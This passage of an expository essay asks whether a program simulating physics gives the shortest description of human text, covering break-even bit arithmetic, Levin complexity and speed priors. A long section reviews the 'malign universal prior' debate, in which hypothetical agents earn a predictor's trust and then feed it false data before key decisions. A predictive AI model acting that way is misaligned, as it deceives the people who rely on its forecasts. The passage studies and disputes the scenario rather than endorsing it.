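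Even when an event is partly random, some programs can encode it in fewer bits than others. A learner might give a new mayor's surname a probability of 1/1,000 based on how common the name is in the text so far, and encoding the name would then take about 10 bits. The physics program would average over every possible history that fits the same text, so its estimate could reflect who had moved to the region and who was likely to run for office. If this raised the probability to 1/500, the name would take about 9 bits. Nobody can run that calculation, so the size of the difference is unknown.

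## At what length of text the physics program becomes shorter

The fixed part of the physics program, which doesn't grow with the text, may be much longer than that of its rivals, so saving one bit on a new mayor's surname matters only if the text allows many such savings. The length of text at which the physics program becomes shorter depends on the difference between the fixed lengths and on how fast the savings add up.

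### The break-even inequality

The physics program has a fixed part of length A, which contains the laws, the starting state, the index and the bridge rule. It assigns probability P(x) to a text x. A rival program has a fixed part of length B and assigns the text probability Q(x). Assume that P is the true distribution, so P(x) is the actual chance that history would produce x.

1. The physics program is shorter on a text x when A + log₂(1/P(x)) < B + log₂(1/Q(x)).
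2. Rearranging gives log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) > A − B.
3. Averaging the left side over all texts of n characters, each weighted by its true probability, gives D(n) = sum over all x of P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).
4. The physics program is therefore shorter on average exactly when D(n) > A − B.

D(n) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is the expected number of extra bits the rival needs over the whole text because its probabilities are wrong. The noise bits don't appear in the inequality because both programs need them.

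For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a rival program that treats the coin as fair uses 1 bit per toss. A program that uses the true probabilities averages only 0.47 bits, so D grows by an average of 0.53 bits per toss. If stating the bias added 100 bits to the second program, it would become the shorter one, on average, after 189 tosses.

D(n) is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls this the information inequality. A rival can therefore be shorter on average only if its fixed part is shorter. If P is right, no program is likely to need many fewer bits than log₂(1/P(x)), so the physics program exceeds the shortest program of any kind by at most about A bits. If A were a million bits, that would be 125 kilobytes, about a tenth of a percent of the best compression of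 enwik9.

### What the inequality assumes

The derivation assumes that physics is computable and that the program's laws give the right probabilities. If the laws were slightly wrong, the physics program would also have an extra loss, and the break-even point would depend on the difference between the two programs' losses.

The text also has to be typical, because D(n) is an average and human history has produced only one body of text. Suppose the physics program saves 10 bits at a time, at random places that average one per thousand characters. Over 100 million characters it would save a million bits, give or take about 3,000, so chance would move the break-even point by only about a third of a percent. In a short text, a single chance saving could determine which program is shorter.

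The meaning of "typical" also has to account for codes designed after seeing the text. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that anyone who has seen a text can design a code that represents it with a single bit. A rival program with English grammar built in has a smaller version of the same advantage, since it gives the actual text a much higher probability than a program that must also give probability to worlds without English. But the built-in grammar is part of B, so the rival gains only if the grammar saves more bits than it takes to state.

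The index and bridge rule also have to stay fixed as the text grows. This is reasonable for one long file, but if the text were in scattered pieces, each piece would need its own address. If each address took 30 bits and the physics program saved 0.01 bits per character, a piece would have to be longer than 3,000 characters to save more bits than its address uses.

### Three illustrations

If the rival's extra loss is a constant g bits per character, D(n) = g × n, and the break-even length is

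n = (A − B)/g.

Nobody has measured the gap g. It can't exceed the rival's rate, which is 0.843 bits per character for the best compressor described above, but it could be arbitrarily close to zero. These cases use invented values of g to show what the formula implies.

A page of 3,000 characters, stored at 8 bits each, takes 24,000 bits. The physics program takes 26,100 bits on Hutter's figures, before any noise bits are added. The stored page is therefore shorter, not counting a brief instruction to print it, and ordinary compression would shorten it further. Even in a universe without chance, where no noise bits are needed, the physics program becomes shorter only when the uncompressed text exceeds about 3,300 characters.

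Suppose the physics program saves 0.001 bits per character compared with its rival. That is one bit every thousand characters, about the saving on the mayor's surname. On a text the size of enwik9, a billion characters, it would save a million bits, nearly forty times the 26,100 bits of its fixed part. Even if the rival's fixed part took no bits, the physics program would be shorter after about 26 million characters.

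Turning physical states into characters may be much harder than Hutter supposes. The bridge rule alone might be a million bits longer than the rival program's whole fixed part, and the laws and index are short enough by comparison to leave out. If the physics program then saves 0.01 bits per character, it breaks even at 100 million characters, a tenth of enwik9. If it saves only 0.001 bits per character, it breaks even at a billion, the length of enwik9.

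The estimate of the bridge rule's length therefore matters less than it first seems. Making the rule a hundred times longer raises the break-even length as much as making the gap a hundred times smaller, and the gap is uncertain by far more than a factor of a hundred.

### When the rival keeps learning

A rival program that trains on the text usually predicts better as it reads more, so its gap with the physics program shrinks. By the chain rule, D(n) is the sum of the expected gaps at each character, given the text before it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses the same rule to bound the total error of Solomonoff's mixture. Whether the physics program ever becomes the shorter of the two depends on how quickly the gaps shrink.

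A slow decline in the gap delays break-even. If the gap is 0.01 bits per character at the millionth character and falls in proportion to n^−0.2, the physics program's total saving passes a million bits at about 240 million characters, compared with 100 million for a constant gap. A faster decline can delay break-even almost indefinitely. *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* states a 1984 theorem of Rissanen's for a model with k adjustable numbers. Under suitable conditions, if the model can represent the true distribution, not knowing the right settings adds about (k/2) log₂ n bits to the length of n encoded characters. To save a million bits compared with a learner that has 50,000 such numbers, the physics program needs about a trillion characters, or about 10⁶⁰ if the learner has 10,000.

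The total gap can also stay below the size of the physics program, however long the text is. A gap that starts at 0.01 bits per character and halves after every million characters adds up to only 20,000 bits over an unlimited text. A physics program of 26,100 bits would therefore never give a shorter total than such a learner if the learner's own fixed size were close to zero.

Language models might give a rough estimate of the rate of decline, since their loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of training text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives this pattern from the statistics of word frequencies. If the part of a text's information that comes from learning grows like n^0.8, the extra loss should fall like n^−0.2, although the exponent in one widely used measurement is closer to −0.1.

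But these curves measure how far a learner's loss is above the rate it would reach after unlimited text, and the physics program also starts above that rate. In the Santa Fe process, a coin toss determines each answer, so even a program with the true distribution needs one bit the first time an answer appears. A learner's loss could follow the n^−0.2 decline exactly and still be no higher than that program's. Only the part of a learner's extra loss that the physics program avoids counts toward D(n), and no published scaling curve separates out that part.

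An online learner still needs bits to encode what it learns. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra bits it uses while training are an upper bound on the description length of its trained parameters, measured against the distribution of parameters that its training procedure tends to produce. A learner with a very short program therefore encodes its parameters in the compressed text instead. This helps the physics program only where it could have derived the same knowledge from its laws.

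### From bits to odds

Under the universal prior, a program's weight after a text is 2^−(fixed length in bits) times the probability it assigned to the text. If one program's total length is d bits shorter than another's, its weight is 2^d times as large, so a 20-bit difference gives odds of about a million to one in favor of the shorter program.

Hutter reaches the same exponent by counting programs instead of weighting them. The count includes all programs up to some very large length. Padding a program with unread bits at the end doesn't change its output. A program that is 20 bits shorter has room for 20 more bits of padding, so it has about a million times as many padded versions.

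Near break-even, the odds change very fast. With a gap of 0.01 bits per character, 2,000 characters add 20 bits on average, so less than a page of text can move the odds between the two programs from even to a million to one. In the second illustration, the physics program ends up 973,900 bits shorter than a rival with no fixed overhead, which gives odds of about 1 followed by 293,000 zeros to one.

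Such odds are a poor measure of how differently the two programs predict. With a gap of 0.001 bits per character, the physics program gives each character a probability only 0.07 percent higher on a geometric average. An ideal predictor could assign the physics program a probability close to 1 and still make forecasts that no reader could distinguish from the rival's.

The odds also compare only two programs, while the ideal predictor gives weight to all programs, including rivals to the physics program that are much better than any compressor in use.

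### The contest with intermediate programs

The strongest rival is probably an intermediate program, because it can use facts about people and events to predict text without having to find those people in a simulated universe or build them out of fields. It still needs rules for turning events into sentences, but those rules start from events such as a town electing a mayor, which are much closer to sentences than magnetic fields are.

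The physics program can therefore be shorter than a text-level program without being the shortest program. The following bit counts are invented, and the totals leave out the noise bits that all three programs need.

| Program | Fixed cost (bits) | Gap (bits per character) | Total at 10 million characters | Total at 1 billion | Total at 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-level | 40,000 | 0.01 | 140,000 | 10,040,000 | 1,000,040,000 |
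| Intermediate | 500,000 | 0.0001 | 501,000 | 600,000 | 10,500,000 |
| Physics | 1,040,000 | 0 | 1,040,000 | 1,040,000 | 1,040,000 |

At a billion characters, the physics program is 9 million bits shorter than the text-level program but 440,000 bits longer than the intermediate one. The physics program becomes the shortest at 5.4 billion characters.

Neural networks show similar changeovers. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) expresses the expected code length as a fixed length plus the number of examples times the divergence per example. The researchers trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape was the reliable clue. Its color was easier to use but less reliable, and a watermark predicted the training answers well but required memorizing many patterns and could mislead on new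 data. As the training data grew, the networks switched clues in the order predicted from the code lengths. The examples were independent of each other and the researchers had planted the clues, so the result supports the general trade-off but gives no evidence about physics in text.

An intermediate program could close the whole gap under a condition given in *Software in the natural world* (2024). The condition is that the large-scale process is informationally closed, meaning that knowing the small-scale details doesn't improve predictions of the process beyond what its own past allows. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject, describes the same property by saying that an observer doesn't need microscopic information to predict the large scale. If human affairs were informationally closed, a program with the exact large-scale rules would give every text its true probability. Its gap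 would then be zero, and the physics program could be shorter only if the fixed part of its length were smaller.

Human affairs are very unlikely to be perfectly closed. A mutation in one virus can start an epidemic, and someone who knew the state of every molecule could predict some epidemics that no historian could. But the text the physics program has already processed contains almost no information about those molecular states, so the program has to store them as noise bits or average over them. The physics program could therefore have hardly any advantage even if human affairs constantly depended on microscopic events.

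An intermediate program can also include pieces of physics. A few lines of code for gravity would let it calculate the dates of eclipses, and a rough model of the weather would help it reproduce reports of harvests and floods. The physics program can then be shorter only if it reduces the length needed to produce the rest of the text.

The best reply for the physics program is that an intermediate program's rules add up. The intermediate program needs separate rules for chemistry, weather, evolution and the general workings of brains, while the physics program gets them all from the same 16,000 bits of laws. If a good account of human behavior takes millions of bits to state directly but follows from physics without them, the fixed part of the intermediate program could even be longer. However, much of what makes people as they are came from accidents of evolution, and the physics program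 needs noise bits to specify these. Nobody knows how many of the remaining regularities follow from the laws and how many came from accidents, and this seems to be the main uncertainty in the comparison.

### The finite stock of human writing

If the physics program saves a constant number of bits per character, however small, it becomes shorter at some length of text, but people may never write that much. For example, if it starts out a million bits longer and saves a trillionth of a bit per character, the two programs are equally long at 10¹⁸ characters. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024. At that rate, and at about four characters per token, reaching 10¹⁸ characters would take between 500 and 1,400 years.

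Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web pages in Google's index now contain about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95 percent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They multiply the number of pages, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page. The total is roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ characters, or two million times the length of enwik9. Their estimate for the whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach, is 3,100 trillion tokens.

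Other counts are lower because they leave out poor or repetitive text. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) puts high-quality web text at 60 to 160 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* gives about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, but this figure also allows for training on the same text several times. Repeating text helps train a network, but it does almost nothing to make the physics program shorter than its competitors, since any decent competing program needs very few bits for a second copy of a page.

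The finite stock of text is less of an obstacle than it might appear. On 2 × 10¹⁵ characters, the physics program could make up a million-bit disadvantage by saving one bit in every two billion characters, or by predicting a hundred thousand facts 10 bits better each. That looks easy against today's compressors. It is impossible to say how hard it would be against the best intermediate program, because the physics program would have to find savings beyond every regularity that saves more bits than it takes to state.

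Because the web is not one file, the index would no longer have a fixed length. A separate 30-bit address for each 7,000-character page would add about 0.004 bits per character, millions of times the saving per character needed to make up the million bits. To avoid this, the program would have to read an archive that already holds the pages and follow the archive's directory. Common Crawl, a public collection of more than 250 billion web pages, comes closest to such an archive. Villalobos and colleagues estimate its size at 130 trillion tokens, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ characters. If its directory let the program reach every page without separate addresses, the physics program would need to save one bit in every 500 million characters to make up the million bits.

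## Programs that simulate a different universe

A program that computes a different universe also counts under the universal prior, as long as it outputs the same text. The break-even comparison left these programs out, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that they may have most of the weight. The inhabitants of the other universe would write out the text on purpose, because they expected somebody elsewhere to be predicting it.

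### How the inhabitants could supply the text

Christiano's argument has six steps.

1. A very short program computes a large universe with simple laws. Christiano thinks that a Turing machine (a minimal abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes) probably needs only two to four internal states for this.
2. If the program runs for long enough, life evolves, and some of it develops into agents, meaning beings that plan to get what they want. They spread until they control most of their universe.
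3. The agents discover that their laws are simple. They infer that programs computing their universe have considerable weight in the universal prior, so their own behavior affects what the prior predicts.
4. They look for people in other universes who use the prior to make important decisions, and work out what data those people will give it.
5. They work out how a short program might read bits out of their universe. If the universe is a grid that started with one live cell, for example, a program could simply keep reading that cell.
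6. They choose one of the target sequences at random, favoring the more important ones, and write it where the short programs would read it.

A program that computes this universe and reads from one of those places will then output the data. The agents write the data there to gain influence. Once their predictions are trusted, they can write something false just before a decision that matters to them. Christiano expects some of them to keep predicting honestly, but most to distort the data at some point.

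The agents have an advantage because they can fit their signal to the shortest read-out rules, whereas a program that computes our universe has to find and decode a disk that nobody designed to be easy to read from outside the universe.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu describes an invented programming language in which every letter of a command must appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write a long program in this language is to write a single command, exec, in repeated letters and have it run an ordinary Python program stored as quoted text. Simulating a different universe might similarly shorten a program that outputs human text.

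### Counting the bits

Unlikely behavior by the agents adds few bits to the program's length. If a civilization follows this strategy with a probability of 1 in 1,000, specifying a history in which it does so takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Christiano suggests that, among programs that do anything interesting, those with such agents have a combined weight of more than 1 in a million or 1 in a billion, which correspond to about 20 and 30 bits.

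Xu's estimate is higher, at 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu counts 6 bytes for the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square, and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. The 6 bytes are the shortest known code for the Game of Life in one programming language, but the shortest in another takes 96. The size of the starting pattern is a guess, since nobody knows whether any pattern that small leads to intelligent life. Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

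These figures cover a universe whose agents write out something that someone is predicting, and our text is only one of their possible targets. If the agents give our text 1/N of their effort, the program needs another log₂ N bits, or about 100 bits for N = 10³⁰. Adding Christiano's 30 bits, and 10 more in case the 30 don't already include the choice of strategy, gives 140 bits, compared with 26,100 for the program that computes our universe. The program that simulates a different universe would remain shorter until N reached about 10⁷⁸⁰⁰.

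N could be enormous, though. If the laws of our universe take 16,000 bits to state, there may be as many as 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁸⁰⁰, other sets of laws of the same length. Agents who couldn't tell which of these mattered would have to divide their effort among all of them. The program would then need 16,000 bits to select our laws, as many as it takes to state them directly.

Even then, the program could leave out most of the index and the bridge rule. The agents could examine each universe and recognize the data that somebody there was trying to predict, so the program wouldn't need instructions for finding and decoding a disk. If each universe had 10²⁰ such collections of data, the total would be about 16,000 + 66 + 40 = 16,106 bits, still roughly 10,000 fewer than the physics program needs. That difference hardly matters for the compressed size of enwik9, but it would give the program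 that simulates a different universe about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the physics program.

Xu instead compares the length of the programs with the amount of data. The knowledge that someone is using the prior, on a particular reference machine, for an important decision comes to at least a megabyte of data. Xu infers that the surviving programs must be at least that long, and so long enough to describe suitable agents in detail. This doesn't follow, because a short program can output a megabyte of data, such as the first million digits of π. The agents' program has to be shorter than the best direct description of the data, which may be far less than a megabyte.

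### What the agents would need to know about human writing

The agents would first need a reason to write out human text. They are interested in data that someone gives to a universal predictor before an important decision, so they are unlikely to choose enwik9, a file that people compress for a prize. A large collection of writing given to a predictor so that it could answer questions would be a better target. If that collection included enwik9, a program that printed only enwik9 would also need bits to specify where the file starts and stops within the collection.

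To reproduce the text, the agents would have to know

- our laws of physics and the starting state of our universe, which they could look for by running short programs;
- which files people here would give to a predictor;
- how those files represent letters as bytes;
- which reference machine the predictor uses, since this affects which read-out rules are short.

Finding all this out might take them billions of years, but the program only has to start their universe and read the result.

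Inhabitants of the simulated universe could not find out how chance events turned out in ours. At best they could calculate the probability of every possible encyclopedia, draw one at random and write it down. Specifying the draw that gives our text takes as many bits as the noise bits it replaces, as with a pseudorandom seed, so simulating another universe can shorten only the fixed part of the program.

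A saving of 26,100 bits, spread over the billion characters of enwik9, is less than 0.00003 bits per character. If the agents' model of human writing were worse than the physics program by more than this on average, the saving would be lost. A rough theory of how civilizations write encyclopedias would therefore be too inaccurate, and the agents would probably have to simulate our physics or find a model of human affairs that was almost as accurate.

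Christiano acknowledges a version of this problem. He says that where an exact simulation of history predicts much better than anything requiring less computation, the prior could be free of such agents once it is conditioned on real data, because the agents may have better uses for their computers. Historical detail seems to matter in this way for human text, which contains names, dates and quotations.

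### Can the inhabitants aim at an output they can't see?

The AI researcher Michael Cohen objects that the agents could never find out which part of their universe the program reads. In his version of the universal prior, a Turing machine computes the universe on its work tapes and prints on a separate, write-only output tape. The agents exist only on the work tapes, which the printed output can't affect, so none of their experiments could reveal what the machine is printing.

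Cohen's example is a machine with ten internal states and three binary tapes, two for work and one for input. The machine can be in 10 × 2³ = 80 situations, and in each one it may print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing. That allows 3⁸⁰ output rules, so specifying one takes about 127 bits. Even if the inhabitants knew everything else about their machine, they would have no reason to prefer one of these rules to another, because for every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally weighted machine prints a 0 there instead.

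So a signal in some conspicuous place would be a guess with little chance of working. Cohen adds that if a program already has a lot of weight, a simple region of its universe is an especially unlikely source of the output, because a much shorter program could have printed the same bits. He also doubts that sensible agents would devote any resources to such a guess. If they think they exist only because their universe has been producing the right output, the safest policy is to carry on as usual.

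Christiano replies that the agents don't have to know the output rule. The universal prior includes their universe with every possible rule attached, and each combination has its own weight. Most of these rules print garbage whatever the agents do, so the agents can ignore them. They can try to control many of the rest at once, for instance by

- copying the data in a huge number of places;
- writing it in the successive values of a single cell;
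- using the region where the universe began;
- encoding it in the most energetic events they can produce, or in clumps of matter the size of stars.

They succeed if the rules they control have more total weight than the programs that read the data from its original source.

This also answers Cohen's point about zeros and ones. Suppose the agents encode the text in light of two frequencies. A rule that reads the frequencies the wrong way round prints the opposite of every bit, so it fails at the start and loses its weight before it can make the opposite prediction later. The ambiguity halves the agents' weight, but rules for reading a disk on Earth have the same ambiguity.

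The agents also don't have to commit fully to sending the signal. Suppose their programs have 1,000 times the weight of the program that reads the real source. If they decide by a coin toss whether to send the signal, the ratio falls to 500, and their share of the weight drops only from 99.9 to 99.8 percent. They can halve what they expect to give up and keep nearly all their influence, but only if they start with a large advantage and have no comparable rivals.

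Xu considers two physical obstacles. First, the simplest rules may start reading at the first moment of the universe, long before anyone is alive to control what they read. But a rule that starts late can still be short if its start time is a round number, and a program that reads a disk on Earth also has to start late. Second, other rules may read a cell more often than any machine could change it, in which case the agents would have to use the simplest rule that is slow enough for them to control.

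### Agents or a direct search

Cohen later conceded that the inhabitants know the output is probably simple to describe in terms of their world. By writing a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere, they make it slightly more likely that the output contains that string. He still objected that a program could do the inhabitants' job without having any inhabitants. It would search possible universes for data that matters to someone's decision and print it, giving each sequence its weight in the universal prior. He estimated how many bits each approach would need.

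| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate (bits) | Likely range after more thought (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| Output has not started before they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a usable output rule | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to write data that matters to others | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later distort it | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total with agents | 96 | |
| Direct search without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

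Cohen then lowered the 40 bits to 25, which brings the total to 81. By his figures, the direct search still has 2⁵¹ times the weight of the agents who end up distorting the data. Christiano objected that 15 + 5 bits implies that only one civilization in a million would try this, which he found surprisingly low. He also thinks that a search for important predictions must be longer than a search for some pattern that agents could deliberately create, such as the most frequently repeated sequence in a universe.

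Christiano's argument about aiming is stronger than Cohen's. Agents can't learn which rule applies to them, as Cohen says, but they can still give a sequence more weight by writing it where many short rules would read it. The dispute over direct search is much closer. A program could apply any test that agents use to choose their targets, without waiting for life to evolve. But 30 bits is under four bytes, which seems far too little to define an important decision in terms of raw physical states, whereas evolution could produce beings who understand the idea without the program defining it. Nobody has written either program, and an error of a few dozen bits in these estimates would reverse the result.

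### Accuracy is no protection

According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), the number of wrong predictions the mixture makes on a deterministic computable sequence is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. This bound seems to rule out lasting interference, because agents who keep writing false data eventually lose their weight in the mixture.

But a limit on the total error still allows a few errors at the worst moments, as with Kosoy's towel, and here the agents choose the moments. The program doesn't need extra code to switch from true to false data, because it only has to compute what the agents decide to do.

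False data is irrelevant to the question of which program best accounts for a text already written. Even if agents reproduced enwik9 perfectly and never lied, which would satisfy every guarantee, the program would still be simulating their universe instead of ours.

### Replies from 2024 and 2025

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a problem with the agents' motive in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The agents could influence the universal prior, but they can't simulate anyone who uses it, because it is uncomputable. They could find and study people who use a computable approximation. But people who need answers in practice would choose one that favors fast programs, and a program that computes a universe before it prints anything is extremely slow. So the agents couldn't influence the approximation those people use.

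If the agents simulate someone whose predictor runs the agents' own program, the simulation also contains another copy of their universe, which contains another, and so on. Each copy runs more slowly than the one that contains it, so by the time the simulated predictor read the agents' signal, they would have written it long before and could no longer change it.

Commenters replied that the agents could reason about the predictor without fully simulating it. A chess program faces a similar regress, since it has to account for an opponent who is anticipating its moves. It can still play well while treating moves deep in its search as random. Nostalgebraist answered that small errors might grow from one level to the next and completely change the outcome. No one in the discussion had a formal model that could settle this.

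For a fixed text, the main difficulty is explaining why the agents would output it. They could write out enwik9 without computing the universal prior, because the file is finite and their simulation of our universe would contain it or give it a probability. But they gain nothing by doing so if nobody can use the prior. Nostalgebraist adds that if the deceivers and the deceived all live in computable universes and reason alike, they would all be better off not interfering with one another's predictions.

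David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the universal prior isn't essential to the argument. A very capable predictor asked about a momentous decision might conclude that simulations of such moments far outnumber real ones, and that it is probably in a simulation. It would then predict whatever the simulators were likely to show it. Here the simulators have influence because they run millions of simulations. Under the universal prior, a single simulation can be enough if it is in a place that takes few bits to specify. Only the universal prior version bears on the shortest program for a text, because additional copies don't shorten the program that reads one of them.

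Cole Wyeth, a former skeptic of the argument, partly accepts it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The universal prior doesn't favor data from places where someone is making predictions over data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so a direct program needs extra bits to single out an inhabited planet. The agents consider only decision-makers, so a program that simulates them doesn't need most of those bits. Wyeth argues that which program is shorter depends on whether the laws of the agents' universe take more bits to specify than a pointer to our planet, and says the answer isn't clear.

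Wyeth quotes a version by Wei Dai in which both universes have the same laws, P. The shortest programs then have lengths of roughly

- for the original: K(P) + K(our starting state, given P) + K(pointer to our planet);
- for a copy: K(P) + K(the other starting state, given P) + K(pointer to the copy).

"Given P" means the program can use the laws without storing them again. If the starting states and pointers are about equally long and the other civilization builds a trillion copies of our world, the copies together have a trillion times the weight of the original, an advantage of about 40 bits. The copies can have this advantage without being in a simpler universe.

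Wyeth still thinks the argument requires a lot of the other universe. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have plenty of computing power and inhabitants who care intensely about universes they can never visit. Those inhabitants might also have to coordinate with rival civilizations. Life has to come early because specifying a very late time could take too many bits. Xu's round numbers avoid this problem only if the agents plan to broadcast at a round-numbered time. Wyeth guesses that such agents probably don't control the universal prior in practice.

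### Which world the winning program would compute

If Christiano's argument holds for human text, the shortest program simulates a different physical world from the one in which people wrote the text. Its stored laws and starting state are those of the agents' universe, and its read-out rule selects a signal the agents made. Our universe would appear in the simulation at most as a calculation on the agents' computers, just as Wikipedia's servers would appear only as patterns of matter in a program that simulates our universe.

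In Wei Dai's version, the program uses our physical laws but starts from a different state, and it reads the text from a copy of human history that someone built. Cohen's direct search would compute our universe along with a great many others and then select the text. Each of these programs simulates physics and could print exactly the same text, so we can't tell from the text alone which one produced it.

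The argument is also stronger for the mixture than for the single shortest program, because the weights of many copies or signals add up. If the agents' program were 10,000 bits shorter than the original, as in the example above, the agents would have both the shortest program and most of the weight. If they instead had a trillion programs, each 20 bits longer than the original, those programs together would have about a million times its weight, but the shortest program would still compute the world in which people wrote the text.

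## What changes when running time is limited

So far, the time a program takes to compute a universe has not reduced its weight. If running time counts too, the physics program may lose almost no weight, or so much that it is no longer a serious candidate. The outcome depends mainly on whether an ordinary computer can simulate quantum mechanics quickly.

### One bit for each doubling

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program of ℓ bits that takes t steps then has a total of

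ℓ + log₂ t,

so each doubling of the time counts as much as one more bit of code. Levin's measure of a text is the smallest such total among all programs that print it.

The formula comes from a method of searching for programs. Suppose a computer runs all programs side by side and gives each program of ℓ bits a share 2^−ℓ of its steps. A program that needs t steps finishes once the computer has taken 2^ℓ × t total steps, and the logarithm of this total is ℓ + log₂ t. For example, a 100-bit program that needs a million steps and a 110-bit program that needs a thousand both finish after the computer has taken about 2¹²⁰ steps.

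Levin's measure is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. To check whether its value for enwik9 is at most B bits, one can run each program of ℓ ≤ B bits for 2^(B−ℓ) steps and ignore those that are still running. Nobody could finish this search with B in the hundreds of millions, but the answer doesn't depend on programs that might run forever. In the Human Knowledge Compression Contest FAQ, Hutter suggests that limits on resources might allow a better lower bound on the compressed size of enwik9, even in a deterministic universe.

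Levin's measure penalizes running time very mildly. In Hutter's example, a decompressor takes 30 days instead of one second. That is about 21 doublings of the running time, so the measure adds about 21 bits, or less than 3 bytes. He concludes that a contest would need a much stronger penalty. The Hutter Prize instead limits programs to roughly 100 hours on one processor core with 10 gigabytes of memory.

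Levin's measure adds only a few hundred bits for the time needed to simulate a whole universe. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the big bang. If a program needs one step for each operation, the measure adds log₂ 10¹²⁰, or about 400 bits. If it needs a million steps for each, the measure adds another 20 bits. Either way, the physics program would go from 26,100 bits to about 26,500, not counting any noise bits.

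Tufazip's decompressor also takes time, running for a week on two processors. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, that is 10²¹ operations, which counts as 70 bits. This leaves the physics program with a net disadvantage of about 330 bits. If it saves 0.001 bits per character, it needs another 330,000 characters to break even, on top of the 26 million it needed before. In a universe without chance events, tufazip would beat the physics program on enwik9 only if each doubling of time counted as more than about 2.5 million bits.

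Chance events seem at first to make the penalty much larger. In the toy universe with one relevant coin and a thousand irrelevant ones, the program that needed only one noise bit had to run 2¹⁰⁰¹ histories. Levin's measure adds 1,001 bits for running them, the same number needed to store every toss.

However, a program that only has to print a known text can avoid this. It can store a suitable pseudorandom seed of about the same length in place of the noise bits, then run a single history. Finding the seed would take an extremely long time, but Levin's measure counts only the running time of the finished program. So the 400-bit figure still holds, provided a program can generate one random history in about 10¹²⁰ steps.

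### The cost of simulating quantum mechanics

An ordinary computer probably can't do that, because Lloyd counted quantum operations, and no one knows how to simulate these on an ordinary computer without using enormously more steps.

If n particles can each be in one of two states, quantum mechanics describes them with 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each combination of states. For 300 particles this is about 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A program that updates them all takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so Levin's measure adds at least n bits.

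A drop of water contains more than 10²¹ molecules, so simulating it exactly in this way would add more than 10²¹ bits. All the text in Google's index, at 8 bits per character, takes less than 10¹⁷ bits. A program that stored all that text uncompressed would therefore have a far smaller total than one that simulated the drop. Lloyd estimated that the matter and radiation in the universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, which implies a penalty of about the same size for simulating the universe.

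Storing a seed doesn't help here. When simulating coin flips, a program can follow one history and ignore the others. But in quantum mechanics, different ways of reaching the same outcome can reinforce each other or cancel, so the probability of an outcome depends on the amplitudes of histories the program would otherwise skip.

This conclusion assumes that ordinary computers need exponential time for such simulations. Nobody has proved this, though nobody has found a method that avoids it. The conclusion also depends on the reference machine being an ordinary computer. A quantum computer could run the simulation in a number of steps closer to Lloyd's figure, which would bring the penalty back down to something like 400 bits. Switching to a quantum reference machine makes little difference to Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time, because each kind of machine can run the other's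 programs.

A program could also save time by approximating the physics. Air, light and neighboring molecules constantly disturb large objects, which destroys most of the interference between their possible histories. Chemists already use approximations that treat the atomic nuclei in a molecule as classical particles and the electrons as quantum ones. A program could use such approximations throughout, with a random number generator for chance events. This would greatly reduce the running time, but the program would need extra code to select which approximation to use where, and it would represent molecules and cells instead of the fundamental fields. Under Levin's measure, the best program that still contains physics is therefore probably much more like an intermediate program.

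### Two priors that treat time differently

Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, makes a predictor weight programs by running time as well as length. A program of ℓ bits that takes t steps gets a weight of roughly 2^(−2ℓ)/t. Doubling the running time halves the weight, and each extra bit of length divides it by four. All the computations that take more than t steps together have at most about 1/t of the total weight.

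For a universe that an ordinary computer can simulate in 10¹²⁰ steps, the time penalty is again a factor of about 2⁴⁰⁰. For a quantum universe, it is astronomically larger. Schmidhuber accepted that if the speed prior holds for our universe, large quantum computers should not work well, because simulating them would take too long. Small quantum computers have so far behaved as quantum mechanics predicts. This is mild evidence against Schmidhuber's view, but we can infer little from it about machines too large to simulate.

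Kosoy has sketched a prior that limits the time for only one part of the program. Her aim was to stop agents in another universe from gaining weight because their signal is easier to read out than a real camera or disk. A hypothesis is generated in four steps:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior. This is the physics, which should be short but may be very slow.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution that often gives large values.
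3. Draw a finite automaton with n states at random. This is a machine that reads its input once and looks up what to do for each symbol in a fixed table.
4. Feed the output of the program into the automaton.

The automaton is the bridge rule. It is fast, but its table can be long and complicated. Kosoy's idea was that every hypothesis would already be allowed a complicated bridge rule, so a simpler rule would no longer be an advantage.

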